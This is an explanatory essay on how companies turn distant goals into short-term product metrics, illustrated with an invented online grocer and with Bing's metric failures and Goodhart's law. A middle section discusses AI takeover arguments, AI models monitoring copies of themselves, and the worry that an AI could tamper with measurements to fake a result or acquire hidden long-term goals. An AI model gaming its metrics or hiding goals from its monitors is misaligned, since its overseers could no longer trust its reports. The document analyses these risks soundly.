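# Short-term product metrics and the long-term goals they stand for

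## How a distant company goal becomes a target for one feature

Companies that run online products usually have goals that lie years away, such as making a profit in a decade or keeping people's trust. But they choose what to build using metrics that move within days, such as page speed, clicks or reported satisfaction. An engineer proposes a change, the company shows it to some of its users for a week or two, and the change stays if the chosen metric has improved. Whether thousands of these small choices add up to the long-term goal is an old question in management. It has become more pressing as companies let AI systems propose changes, write the code and judge the results.

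The habit of giving each part of a company its own target owes much to the management writer Peter Drucker, who popularised "management by objectives" in 1954. In *Management by Objectives and Self-Control*, Drucker argues that everyone in a business contributes something different and these contributions have to fit together, but managers do not automatically work toward a common goal. Each manager, from the "big boss" to the production foreman, therefore needs objectives that state what his own unit must produce. Andrew Grove, who later ran Intel, reduced the method to two questions, which appear in Google's *Set goals with OKRs*: where do I want to go, and how will I pace myself to see if I am getting there? The answer to the first is the "objective", and the milestones that answer the second are the "key results", hence OKRs. The investor John Doerr learned the method from Grove at Intel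 and presented it in 1999 to the whole of Google, then a few dozen people. In *Measure What Matters*, Doerr holds that once a team has completed all its key results the objective is "necessarily achieved", and that if it is not, the OKR was badly designed. This makes the claim true by definition, so all the difficulty lies in choosing the key results. Google's own guide lists key results that fail to cover the objective among the common mistakes. In 2008 Google set a company-wide OKR on latency, the delay before a user gets a response.

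### From profit in ten years to a tenth of a second

Larkfield, an invented company, sells groceries online. Its leaders want an annual profit of $500 million ten years from now. Nobody can use that number to decide what to do this week, so the leaders pick a north star metric, a company-wide measure that changes faster than the goal but slower than the metrics a single team works on. They pick one-year retention, the share of today's customers who will still order in twelve months. Retention is currently 80 percent.

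The leaders assume here that profit will come from customers who stay, which is plausible for a grocer. But retention already leaves out what suppliers charge, what it costs to win new customers, any rival that opens in year four, and any product Larkfield has not thought of yet. It also leaves out margin. Larkfield could raise retention by selling milk below cost, and its north star metric would improve every quarter until the company ran out of money.

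Twelve months is still far too long to wait to judge a new page layout. Larkfield's analysts therefore look for proxy metrics, quick measures that have moved together with retention in the past, and combine them into an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), the single measure the company uses to judge an experiment. Larkfield's OEC gives 70 percent of the weight to the change in orders per customer over two weeks and 30 percent to the change in visits per customer. Netflix does much the same. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) describe a decision metric that they built there as a weighted sum of component metrics and compared with its predecessor on 123 past tests. Netflix had since computed the new metric for 257 tests.

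Using the weights means assuming that the next change will work like the earlier ones. If Larkfield learned them from tests of recipes and layouts, they may be wrong for a change in delivery fees. Any effect that takes more than two weeks to appear is now left out as well, such as a customer putting up with bad substitutions until the third month and then leaving. Some customers are also left out. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, points out that short tests over-represent the most active users and can miss anyone who stayed away during the test.

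Larkfield's search team of six engineers cannot do much with the OEC either, because orders depend on prices, stock and delivery vans at least as much as on search. The team needs a number that its own work can change, so its manager chooses a feature metric, the time the results page takes to load, and sets a target of cutting it from 900 milliseconds to 800 by the end of the quarter.

The manager assumes that a faster page brings more orders. Related evidence comes from *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, which describes experiments in which Google deliberately slowed its results page. An extra 100 milliseconds before the page began to arrive cut daily searches per user by 0.20 percent over four weeks, while an extra 50 had no measured effect. Across delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds, the loss was 0.2 to 0.6 percent, according to Google Research's *Speed Matters*. To use these figures,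 Larkfield has to assume that speeding a page up helps as much as slowing it down hurts, and that a grocer's orders respond to speed as searches do. The manager's assumption also leaves out what the page contains. A results page loads faster if it shows four products instead of twenty, or omits the photographs and the allergy information.

The analysts can now multiply the steps together. Suppose that saving 100 milliseconds raises the OEC by 0.2 percent, and that each 1 percent rise in the OEC raises retention by 0.1 percentage points. The search team's work for the quarter would then raise retention by 0.02 percentage points. This arithmetic holds only if the change affects retention solely through the OEC, a condition statisticians call full mediation. Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change to a service violates this condition, because the change keeps affecting users after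 the test ends.

The inference is even weaker when it relies on correlations instead of causal effects. If the OEC has a correlation of 0.6 with both speed and retention, the correlation between speed and retention can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, so it may be negative even though the other two are positive.

### How a test decides a launch

To find out whether the faster page works, Larkfield runs an A/B test. Its software randomly assigns each customer to the old page or the new one and keeps them there throughout. Dmitriev and Wu (2016) explain in *Measuring Metrics* that holidays, competitors' moves and the launch of other features affect both groups alike, so apart from chance, a difference between the groups must come from the change. To allow for chance, analysts usually call a difference statistically significant only if two groups with identical pages would show one that large less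 than one time in twenty. Companies also tend to start with a small test. Bing (2013), Microsoft's search engine, described on its blog how it runs a small experiment first and then shows the change to about 10 percent of its users.

Testing ideas against a metric is appealing because people are bad at guessing what will work. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

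Larkfield launches a feature only if the OEC rises significantly and no guardrail metric worsens beyond a set limit. *A dirty dozen* (Dmitriev and colleagues, 2017) describes guardrails as measures that do not clearly indicate whether a feature has succeeded, but that the company does not want to harm significantly. Page load time, a target for Larkfield's search team, is a guardrail for all teams at Bing and at Microsoft's MSN portal. For the search team, sensible guardrails would be the share of searches that end with something in the basket and the number of complaints. The page with four products would probably fail on the basket measure.

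In a passage that appears in Leadership Library's *High Output Management*, a summary of Grove's book, Grove compares an indicator to the view from a bicycle, because you steer where you look. A manager who watches inventory will drive it down, which is good until the company runs short. To prevent this, Grove recommends pairing indicators.

Guardrails cover only the harms that somebody thought of in advance, and a test may be too small to detect a real harm. "No significant change in complaints" can mean that complaints held steady or that the test had too few customers to tell.

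In practice, teams also don't always follow the launch rule strictly. The search team's test may well fail to detect an effect as small as 0.2 percent on the OEC, while load time has clearly fallen by 100 milliseconds and no guardrail has moved. A reasonable manager would probably launch, and the decision would then rest on the feature metric instead of the OEC. People keep some discretion over launches. Sigerson and colleagues found agreement among their experts that test estimates are one of several inputs to a launch, alongside judgments of costs and benefits that the metrics leave out.

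### Why the company cannot wait for the distant goal

No test can measure the effect on the ten-year goal, because that would take ten years. Even if Larkfield's leaders waited twelve months and measured the effect on retention directly, they would almost certainly learn nothing about the faster page.

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the number of customers that each group needs:

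n = 2ω(z + 0.84)² / τ²

Here τ is the size of the effect the company hopes to detect, ω is the metric's variance across customers, z is the threshold for significance (1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level), and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. With retention at 80 percent, ω is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The hoped-for effect of 0.02 percentage points makes τ 0.0002, so each group needs about 49 million customers. For load time, assuming a standard deviation of 800 milliseconds across customers, the same formula gives fewer than 800 per group. Because τ is squared in the formula, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many customers. Chou reports that most product changes at subscription services affect retention too little for anything but a very large test to detect.

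In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026), working at the online retailer Zalando, examined 262 experiments on one consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each group. The north star metric was profit during the test and the four weeks after it, which is itself a short-term stand-in for what a board of directors cares about. Only about 10 percent of the variation in measured profit effects across experiments was real, and the rest was sampling error. For the median proxy metric, the real share was 76 percent. The 10 percent figure is a rough estimate, with an interval that includes zero, and Provenzano does not claim that other platforms have north stars as noisy as this one. He does point out that any platform would face a circular problem, because confirming that a proxy is good requires the slow, noisy measurement that the company adopted the proxy to avoid.

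Longer tests help less than one might expect. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists problems with them, including that browsers lose the cookies sites use to recognise returning users, and that the people still present after several months are not a fair sample of those who began. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop all agreed that platforms care most about outcomes they cannot feasibly observe in an experiment, and that the most common practice is to run short tests and extrapolate.

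These constraints explain what practitioners ask of a metric. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, require a metric to be measurable and computable within the experiment, sensitive enough to register the changes the company makes, and timely. The overall evaluation criterion (OEC) that a company builds from such metrics should also be "believed to causally impact long-term objectives". A company can check the other properties in an afternoon with old data, but it mostly has to take the causal one on trust. Dmitriev and Wu borrow two requirements from the management literature. Improving the metric should move the company toward its long-term outcomes, and individual teams should be able to affect the metric directly. Larkfield's load time easily meets the second requirement, but it is much harder to say whether it meets the first.

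### What happened at Bing

Around 2012 Bing's top executives had two main long-term goals. One was query share, Bing's share of all searches made across all search engines in a month. The other was revenue per search. Then a bug in an experiment gave one group of users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues, who worked on Microsoft's experiments at the time, report that distinct queries per user in that group rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. If Bing had judged changes by these short-term numbers alone, it should have made its search engine worse on purpose. The numbers rose because people who did not find what they wanted searched again, and because they clicked on advertisements, which had become more relevant relative to the ordinary results.

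The team's answer was to take the goal apart. Bing could not measure the whole market inside a test, but it could measure its own queries, which are a product of three things:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't measure success in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session can mislead, because a rise may mean that people are struggling, and a fall may mean either that they are finding answers sooner or that they have given up. The team therefore wanted this number to fall only where users had completed their task. It chose sessions per user as the measure to raise, because satisfied people come back, and made it a key part of Bing's OEC. The team aimed to increase revenue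 only if sessions per user did not suffer. No controlled experiment can show that a better experience will in time bring more users per month, and Kohavi and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming it.

In *The Perils of Experimenting With the Wrong Metrics*, Noronha (2018), who worked on Bing, recalls a slower version of the same failure that didn't involve a bug. For years, he writes, his team picked the winners of its tests by queries per user. Features that made people search more kept winning, and the team celebrated each win as "related searches" and similar suggestions pushed the actual results further down the page. Queries per user rose, but users grew more frustrated and still switched to Google. This is one person's recollection, on the blog of a firm that sells testing software. It is in some ways more worrying than the bug, which anyone would have caught, because the changes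 that crowded the page had each passed a test.

Later evidence supports the team's choice of direction. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Bing deliberately degraded its results in a further experiment, users first put more effort into rewording their queries and then gradually came back less often.

In practice, though, sessions per user worked poorly as a metric. Dmitriev and Wu took a collection of past Bing experiments that a panel had labelled as good or bad for users, drawing on user studies and feedback as well as metrics, and counted how often each metric moved significantly in the direction of the label. Sessions per user scored lowest of the common metrics they compared because it hardly moved in either direction. People need roughly the same number of searches whatever Bing does, so a rise means winning searches from a rival within a couple of weeks. Click rates on web results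 did much better. Queries per user agreed with the labels best when a fall was counted as good, the reverse of how Noronha's team had read it. Measures of how the system runs rather than what users do, a category that includes Larkfield's load time, were quite sensitive but agreed with the labels rather poorly.

In its delay experiments, Google took more searches as a sign of more satisfied users, while Bing came to take more searches per session as a likely sign of trouble. Both interpretations can be right. Google changed only the speed of the page, so a drop in searches plausibly meant that people were using the service less. At Bing the results had changed, and users searched more to make up for worse results. Whether a rise in searches is good therefore depends on what caused it, which the search count alone doesn't show.

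Whether the search team's 100-millisecond saving brings Larkfield closer to its $500 million goal depends on how the team achieved it and on whether the assumptions linking the metric to that goal hold. One view is that they hold often enough, and that short-term metrics people can read and correct are a safer way to direct AI systems than a ten-year goal would be. Another is that managers and engineers stop noticing the assumptions and come to treat the metric as the goal. Some AI safety researchers also expect that a capable AI system told to save 100 milliseconds will find ways to record that saving without making search faster.

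## The case for short-term metrics that people can read

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a detailed case for short-term metrics in their November 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard who now also works on AI alignment at OpenAI. The essay is mainly about whether AI systems with plans of their own could take control from people. Barak and Edelman assume for the sake of argument that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but they doubt that it would beat people who have AI tools for short-term work.

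Short-term work here means making something that others can judge on its own merits, such as a program, a bridge design or a scientific paper. Long-term work means setting a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. If AI's advantage lies mostly in short-term work, a company can give that work to AI and leave strategy to people without losing much.

### Five steps from a proposal to a verdict

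Barak described how such a company would operate in the comments under the essay, while answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Suppose a company wants to maximise its profit a decade from now. Its leaders chart a strategy and then give the developers concrete goals with clear metrics. Each new feature goes through five steps:

1. Someone proposes the feature and says which metric it will improve, such as latency, click-through on advertisements or satisfaction.
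2. Someone writes the code.
3. Someone reviews and tests the code.
4. The company deploys the feature, possibly with an A/B test.
5. Someone evaluates the result.

AI may take part in every step, but Barak expects a different AI component to do each one, as different employees do today, and each component to have its own objective. The one that writes code would learn to minimise bugs, and the one that tests it would learn to find as many as possible. No single system would do everything with the ultimate aim of pleasing the managers.

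At Larkfield, the invented grocer, an AI component might propose loading product photographs only when a customer scrolls down to them, and claim that this will save 100 milliseconds. Larkfield's managers don't need to understand the code to check whether the page now loads in 800 milliseconds instead of 900. Barak contrasts this kind of claim with a plan in which a company makes a move, its competitors respond, the company responds in turn, and it eventually dominates the market. The managers could not test that plan until the whole sequence had happened. Agents that run much of the five-step process now exist, so companies can already try Barak's arrangement.

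People who run product experiments also have reason to like short-term metrics because the alternative is usually somebody's opinion. If one in three of Larkfield's ideas succeeded, as at Microsoft, and it launched thirty a year on judgement alone, about twenty would not do what their designers promised, and Larkfield would not know which ones.

Microsoft's success rate is much weaker evidence that metrics are a better guide than people's judgment to a goal ten years away, because the company scored the ideas by the metrics themselves. An idea that made customers trust the company more, without changing what they did during the test, would count as a failure. In the Bing tests that Noronha remembers, features that made the search engine worse kept winning. Testing ideas is still sensible, but someone has to choose the right metric.

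### The AI advisor and the AI CEO

Barak and Edelman compare two ways in which a company might use AI for strategy. In the "AI advisor" model, leaders ask an AI system to simulate the effects of their decisions and perhaps suggest other decisions. People make the decision and evaluate the result. The advisor must also explain how the decision would improve a metric that people can interpret, as in their example of selling a product at a loss to increase market share.

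In the "AI CEO" model, the AI system chooses a whole strategy. The steps don't have to improve anything measurable, there is no short explanation of why the strategy is good, and the company benefits only if it follows the strategy for a long time. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen. The sacrifice works because the program has a good answer to every reply the opponent could make, and to every reply after that. The only full explanation may be the tree of all these possibilities, which has about 590 trillion branches after ten turns if there are 30 legal moves at each turn.

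A company could still follow such advice if it trusted the system enough. Barak and Edelman think a sensible board wouldn't, since people argue even about how good human chief executives are. They also consider an AI chief executive that has better intuition than a person but can't explain it. They can't rule this out, but in 2022 they saw no evidence for it in what deep learning had achieved. They add that a great chief executive's intuition is often about which metric matters most, for instance that users' experience should come before this year's profit.

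Barak later defined the term more exactly in the comments, calling a strategy purely long-term if progress on no combination of short-term metrics explains it. A board that watches only those metrics cannot tell a brilliant strategy of this kind from a bad one, possibly for years. That seems a strong reason not to follow an unexplained plan from a system that has not earned trust. Barak makes a similar point about AI in general in his blog post *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), where he writes that people will trust AI only if they can follow its decisions and see that it complies with their rules.

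Some strategies that nobody can check early are still worth pursuing. Suppose Larkfield could build its own warehouses. For three years costs would rise, more deliveries would be late and every metric would get worse, but after that the company would have a lasting advantage over its rivals. A rule that every step must improve a metric would forbid the warehouses. But Barak applies the rule to features and leaves the leaders free to decide on warehouses. So the company gives up only the good strategies that an AI would have found and its leaders would have missed. If extra intelligence is of little use for long-term planning, there are few such strategies.

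### Does more intelligence help a company plan further ahead?

Barak and Edelman think intelligence gives less of an advantage over longer horizons, and they use weather forecasting to explain why. Over a few days, a large computer model predicts far better than a simple rule. Further ahead, the model's errors grow until it does no better than the seasonal average. More computing power helps in between, where the weather is hard but still possible to predict. They expect companies and countries to be at least as unpredictable, because so many people are reacting to one another.

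Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, objected that this misapplies chaos theory. Many chaotic systems confined to fixed bounds do settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they start. But wealth and technology have no upper limit that matters on the timescale of a company or a country. They have grown for a long time without settling down, which leaves room for a better planner to gain an advantage and build on it.

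If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 7 percent a year while the other grows by 5 percent, the first is 21 percent larger after ten years and 46 percent larger after twenty. Someone who can reliably find those extra two percentage points of growth therefore gains more over a long horizon than over a short one.

Barak answered Kosoy by separating the predictable part of the future from the chaotic part. He argued that a simple rule captures the predictable part about as well as anything can, and that the chaotic part is just noise over the long run. Noise also degrades complicated rules more than simple ones. For example, a plan that depends on one forecast with a 90 percent chance of being right will usually work, but a plan that needs twenty such independent forecasts to all be right has about a 12 percent chance.

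A good planner, however, would revise the plan whenever a forecast failed instead of fixing all twenty steps in advance. Kosoy adds, in a reply that appears in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, that slow and fast processes run at the same time and influence one another, so a planner can begin with the slow ones and work back to what to do now. Neither Barak nor Kosoy offered a measurement of how much a smarter planner gains over ten years, and the weather comparison cannot supply one.

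Barak and Edelman take their evidence from people, using figures from Dal Bó and colleagues on how Swedish men in various occupations scored in the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above it, although the chief executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

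Christiano thought this was the weakest part of the essay. He pointed out that the many kinds of cognitive ability are only modestly correlated, so the people who are best at one are rarely best at another. Experience also matters a great deal, and companies don't always pick the best candidate. He thought chief executives' high pay and above-average scores were, if anything, some evidence that ability has a large effect on how a company does.

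A calculation supports him. Suppose that boards chose the best one person in a thousand at running companies, and that skill at running companies had a correlation of only 0.25 with the test score. The people chosen would then score 0.84 standard deviations above average on the test, almost exactly the Swedish figure, even though ability helped at every level. In the same Swedish data, scores also rise with company size. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored about 0.4 standard deviations above average, and those with 25 to 249 scored about 0.6. We would not expect that pattern if ability mattered less for bigger decisions.

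Human test scores are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range. Barak acknowledged in the comments that he could not rule out a change somewhere beyond that range, but he saw no evidence for one and plenty of evidence that AI helps with medium-term tasks. That is a fair reason for a company to start with medium-term tasks, but it doesn't establish that human leaders lose little by keeping strategic decisions for themselves.

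### Checking the work

Even if an AI were a better strategist, people might prefer work they can check. Barak and Edelman rely on a common theme in theoretical computer science, that verifying an answer is easier than finding it. They note that it took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, and undergraduates now learn it. Similarly, an AI system might need enormous effort to find a solution and still be able to explain it to a much simpler checker.

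This works well for the 100 milliseconds, which Larkfield can measure with a timer. Kosoy objected that many short-term goals are hard to specify. Her example was hacking and defending against it. Barak replied that hacking is well specified, because an attack either works or doesn't. Kosoy agreed that the example was an especially bad one for her argument, but she still held to the argument. A proof that a program is secure covers only the model of the computer used in the proof, and an attacker may exploit the hardware instead. Larkfield has the same difficulty with a goal such as "show customers what they are looking for". It could finish the work within a week and still have no agreed way of checking it.

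Christiano was concerned about who does the checking. He imagined people who know nothing about software or logistics overseeing the senior engineers who are building Amazon. The engineers care only about how their decisions look today. They propose changes, criticise one another's proposals and suggest short tests, and the overseers have to decide who is right. Christiano thought that people who depend on experts usually get good results because they have built up trust over a long time. He did not think a layperson could settle a dispute between two senior engineers.

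A simple metric removes part of this problem, since the overseers can read the page's load time without settling any dispute. They still need an expert to tell them whether the faster page has lost something that no metric covers. But Christiano was fairly optimistic that mutual checks could work even for AI somewhat beyond human ability. He also agreed with Barak that AI would mostly be good at short tasks, while people would stay competitive for longer on larger questions. His main worry is AI that learns to tamper with the measurements, and this worry doesn't depend on the AI being a good strategist.

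### Can AI components check one another?

The separate components in Barak's process are meant to supply some of the expertise that human overseers lack. If the component that writes Larkfield's code leaves out allergy information to make the page faster, the testing component has an incentive to report it. Barak originally expected developers to train each component on its own large body of data. He acknowledged that two components trained together might settle into behaviour that scored well for both but was useless to the company. He later added that he would not simply set a coder against a tester rewarded for the number of bugs it found. Such a tester could fill its reports with trivial bugs.

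Christiano thought it unrealistic to train the components separately and hope that they would work well as a team. Companies have also moved away from Barak's original picture, and now often use copies of one general model for different jobs. In comments from 2026, Barak says that a professor would be unwise to let a student supervise his twin brother's exam, but he defends AI developers' regular practice of having one copy of a model monitor another. He argues that this works because current models basically do the task in their instructions. If one copy is told to do a job and another is told to report how well the first did it, each will follow its instructions. Developers can then add more monitors and vary their instructions.

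Extra monitors help a lot if their mistakes are independent. If each detects half of all violations, five together miss only about 3 percent. But copies of one model share their training and are likely to share blind spots. If no copy can detect one violation in ten, the group misses at least 10 percent, however many monitors the company adds. The components can therefore fail as checks on one another without conspiring. Barak's argument about the twins answers the worry about conspiracy, but to address shared blind spots, Larkfield would want a different model, a person or a direct measurement at some point in the process.

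### Do short tasks keep an AI's goals short?

Barak and Edelman also hope that an AI component will not develop a distant goal of its own if its developers train it only on short tasks. Their essay gives a technical reason to expect short tasks in training. Suppose a system receives a reward only after H steps, and at each step has a probability q of reaching a dead end. The chance that it ever reaches the reward is

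(1 − q)^H

With q at 1 percent, the system reaches the goal in 37 percent of attempts if the task has 100 steps, but in only about 4 of every 100,000 attempts if it has 1,000. It therefore has very little to learn from on long tasks. Games avoid part of this problem because the rules limit the possible moves and because a program, unlike a company, can return to an earlier position and try something else.

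According to Barak and Edelman, a long-term goal will reliably emerge from training on short tasks only if it helps with those tasks, or at least consistently goes along with them. They imagine an AI developer that is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests, and that later writes the tests as well. They see no reason to fear that it would write a faulty test, accepting a low score on that task to get high scores on later ones, because the training rewarded each task separately and never rewarded giving up one task for another.

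They say something similar already happens in language models, which learn to predict the next word. Once a text has repeated "blah" about ten times, the next "blah" is easy to predict. A model optimizing its total score over a long text might therefore make a few bad predictions and then repeat "blah" forever. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they had in mind, did not do this.

Kosoy answered that a selection process can produce goals quite different from the one it selects for. Evolution selected for passing on genes, and it produced people who want many other things. A system might likewise develop a long-term goal and do its short tasks well during training because that served the goal. Barak called this "a very interesting technical question". The essay is not entirely consistent about it. In the main text, short-term systems "cannot by design" have long-term goals, but according to a footnote,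 developers might produce such goals by accident. The "blah" example is useful evidence, but it shows only that one model did not sacrifice the present for the future in one simple setting.

### What the evidence of 2026 adds

If Barak and Edelman are right about horizons, AI should by now be much further ahead on work that people can quickly check than on open-ended work. That is roughly what has happened. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

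The research group Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two of Anthropic's Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

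These results support giving AI the checkable parts of the work, at least for now, though not the reason Barak and Edelman gave for doing so. If open-ended work were hard for AI because the world is too unpredictable for intelligence to help, people would do no better. But Epoch expects its own employees to do better than the models did. A more likely explanation is that developers can train AI more easily on tasks with a clear score, so AI's disadvantage on open-ended work could disappear. Epoch did not ask any model for a ten-year company strategy, so the prediction about very long horizons remains untested.

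Epoch's report also compares OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. They roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but when people graded the work by hand, Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Fable. A manager who chose between them by the index alone would have missed that difference. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. At Larkfield, an evaluating component with the same bias might approve the AI's page over a better one from the search team.

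It is uncertain how long the gap will last. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, Windows on Theory (2025), Barak assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles every six months. He suspects that real work carries a "messiness tax", so that AI can handle messy tasks only a fixed fraction as long as those it completes on tidy benchmarks. If that fraction were a tenth, messy work would stay about 20 months behind. If the fraction were shrinking, the lag would grow. Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress on tidy work. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a researcher at METR, which measures these task lengths, made predictions for 2026 in January and a month later thought that those for software engineering were much too conservative.

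Barak now describes AI differently than he did in 2022, when he and Edelman called it an open question whether successful AI with strategies lasting years would exist. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026) discusses an OpenAI model that had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning filled 125 pages, and Barak concludes that it can clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans". By the standard of the 2022 essay, though, a mathematical result is short-term work, because other people can check it when it is finished. The model carried out a very long chain of reasoning, but it did not have to predict what customers or competitors would do in ten years.

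Barak still prefers short horizons. In a 2026 comment about careers in AI safety, he advises people to look for measurable impact within roughly a year, because the future beyond that is extremely uncertain.

The argument for trusting the AI components has changed more. In 2022, it was that short-term training would keep their goals short-term. Barak now relies mostly on the observation that current models cut corners or misread instructions but do not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. He calls this "bounded misalignment" and says that it might not last as models become more capable. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Windows on Theory (2026), he also writes that AI has arguably passed the level at which reliable human supervision alone can keep it safe, and that using models to monitor other models has made up for this. Under this arrangement, people at Larkfield could still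 read the load time, but they would depend on AI to tell them how the code achieved it.

Barak names two developments that would undermine this kind of monitoring. One is evidence that models have persistent goals, which stay the same whether a model is doing the work or checking it. The other would be companies switching from many separate agents, each with limited information, to a single AI that knows everything and talks to everyone. Larkfield might well be tempted to switch, since one assistant that remembered every past experiment would be more convenient than a proposer, a coder and a tester that each see only part of the work.

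## The case that the metric replaces the goal

Barak and Edelman's company depends on people remembering what a short-term metric is for when they read it. Researchers in management, economics and psychology have doubted for decades that people reliably do this. They argue that once a company pays or judges people by a measure, those people start working to improve the measure and neglect the goal it stood for.

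The management scholar Steven Kerr gave this claim its best-known form in a 1975 essay, which he later updated. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) lists cases where managers hope for one thing but reward another. For example, they hope for long-term growth but reward quarterly earnings, and they hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects.

One of his cases closely resembles a modern feature metric. An insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, so it counted returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, while those who received too much usually kept quiet. The company also tracked how many claims its staff paid within two days, and writing to a doctor about an unclear claim took time. New employees soon learned an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" A manager who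 looked only at complaints would have thought the staff were becoming more accurate.

Kerr chose his examples to illustrate a folly, so they don't show how common it is, and some may not be follies. Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have two conflicting goals, and that it can be wise to reward one while hoping for the other. If Larkfield's engineers already care about careful work but tend to forget about speed, rewarding speed might give the company a better balance of the two.

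*On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises accounting researchers after Kerr for reducing the reward system to incentive pay and writing as if measuring and paying were enough to get the behaviour a company wants.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure when people use it for control. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, formulated it while writing about monetary policy. The British authorities had adopted a new approach in 1971, and in *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) calls the experience of running it troublesome and at times unhappy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, which says that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The more familiar version, "When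 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

Suppose faster pages at Larkfield have gone along with more orders because good engineers built those pages, and good engineers also get the search results right. Once the company sets a target for speed, engineers will look for other ways to make pages faster, including showing fewer products. The old relationship between speed and orders may not hold for pages made faster this way.

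The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law is about the measure ceasing to be informative. Campbell's claim is broader because it adds that the work itself gets worse.

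Campbell's examples include a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by saying that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test. Campbell still thought that achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers were aiming at general competence, but the same test became a bad indicator when the contractors' income depended on it.

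He also described police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, and some burglars apparently confessed to crimes they hadn't committed. These confessions raised the share of crimes recorded as solved but made the outcomes less just.

Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Neither law is quantitative, so a company can't use either one to work out how hard it can optimize a metric before the metric stops reflecting the goal. Economists have tried to work out when optimizing a metric does harm.

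### Paying for one part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why many employees receive a fixed wage when, according to the standard theory of the time, companies should tie pay to results much more often than they do. Their explanation is that most jobs involve several tasks. A bonus for one task makes people work harder but draws their attention away from the others.

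In their model, a worker decides how many hours to spend on each of two tasks and cares only about the total. She works willingly for a fixed wage up to a certain number of hours. The company can measure one task but not the other.

Suppose an engineer on Larkfield's search team will work 40 hours a week for her salary. She can spend them on making the page faster or on maintainability, which means keeping the code easy for other engineers to understand and change. The first few hours on either task are the most useful, so suppose that

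weekly value = $1,000 × √(hours on speed) + $1,000 × √(hours on maintainability)

On a fixed salary, she doesn't mind how she divides her time. Her manager asks her to spend 20 hours on each task, and Larkfield gets $8,944 of value a week.

Now Larkfield offers her a bonus for every millisecond she saves. Maintainability work earns her no bonus, so she spends all her time on speed. If the bonus also persuades her to work 50 hours a week instead of 40, the value of her speed work rises by 58 percent, from $4,472 to $7,071, and her manager sees an excellent quarter. But she now produces nothing else, so her total output is worth 21 percent less than before, and Larkfield also has to pay the bonus. She would have to work 80 hours a week on speed to produce as much as she used to in 40.

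A smaller bonus doesn't solve the problem in this model, because speed still pays better than maintainability. The worker will divide her time only if an extra hour earns her the same on both tasks. Larkfield can't measure maintainability and so can't pay for it, which means it shouldn't pay for speed either. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be best even if the worker doesn't mind the risk of a variable income.

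This result is so stark partly because the engineer has no preference of her own between the tasks. If she takes pride in clean code, a small bonus for speed might move only a few of her hours away from it. Tidying the code may also make it easier to speed up. In that case a bonus for speed encourages both tasks, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula gives a larger bonus.

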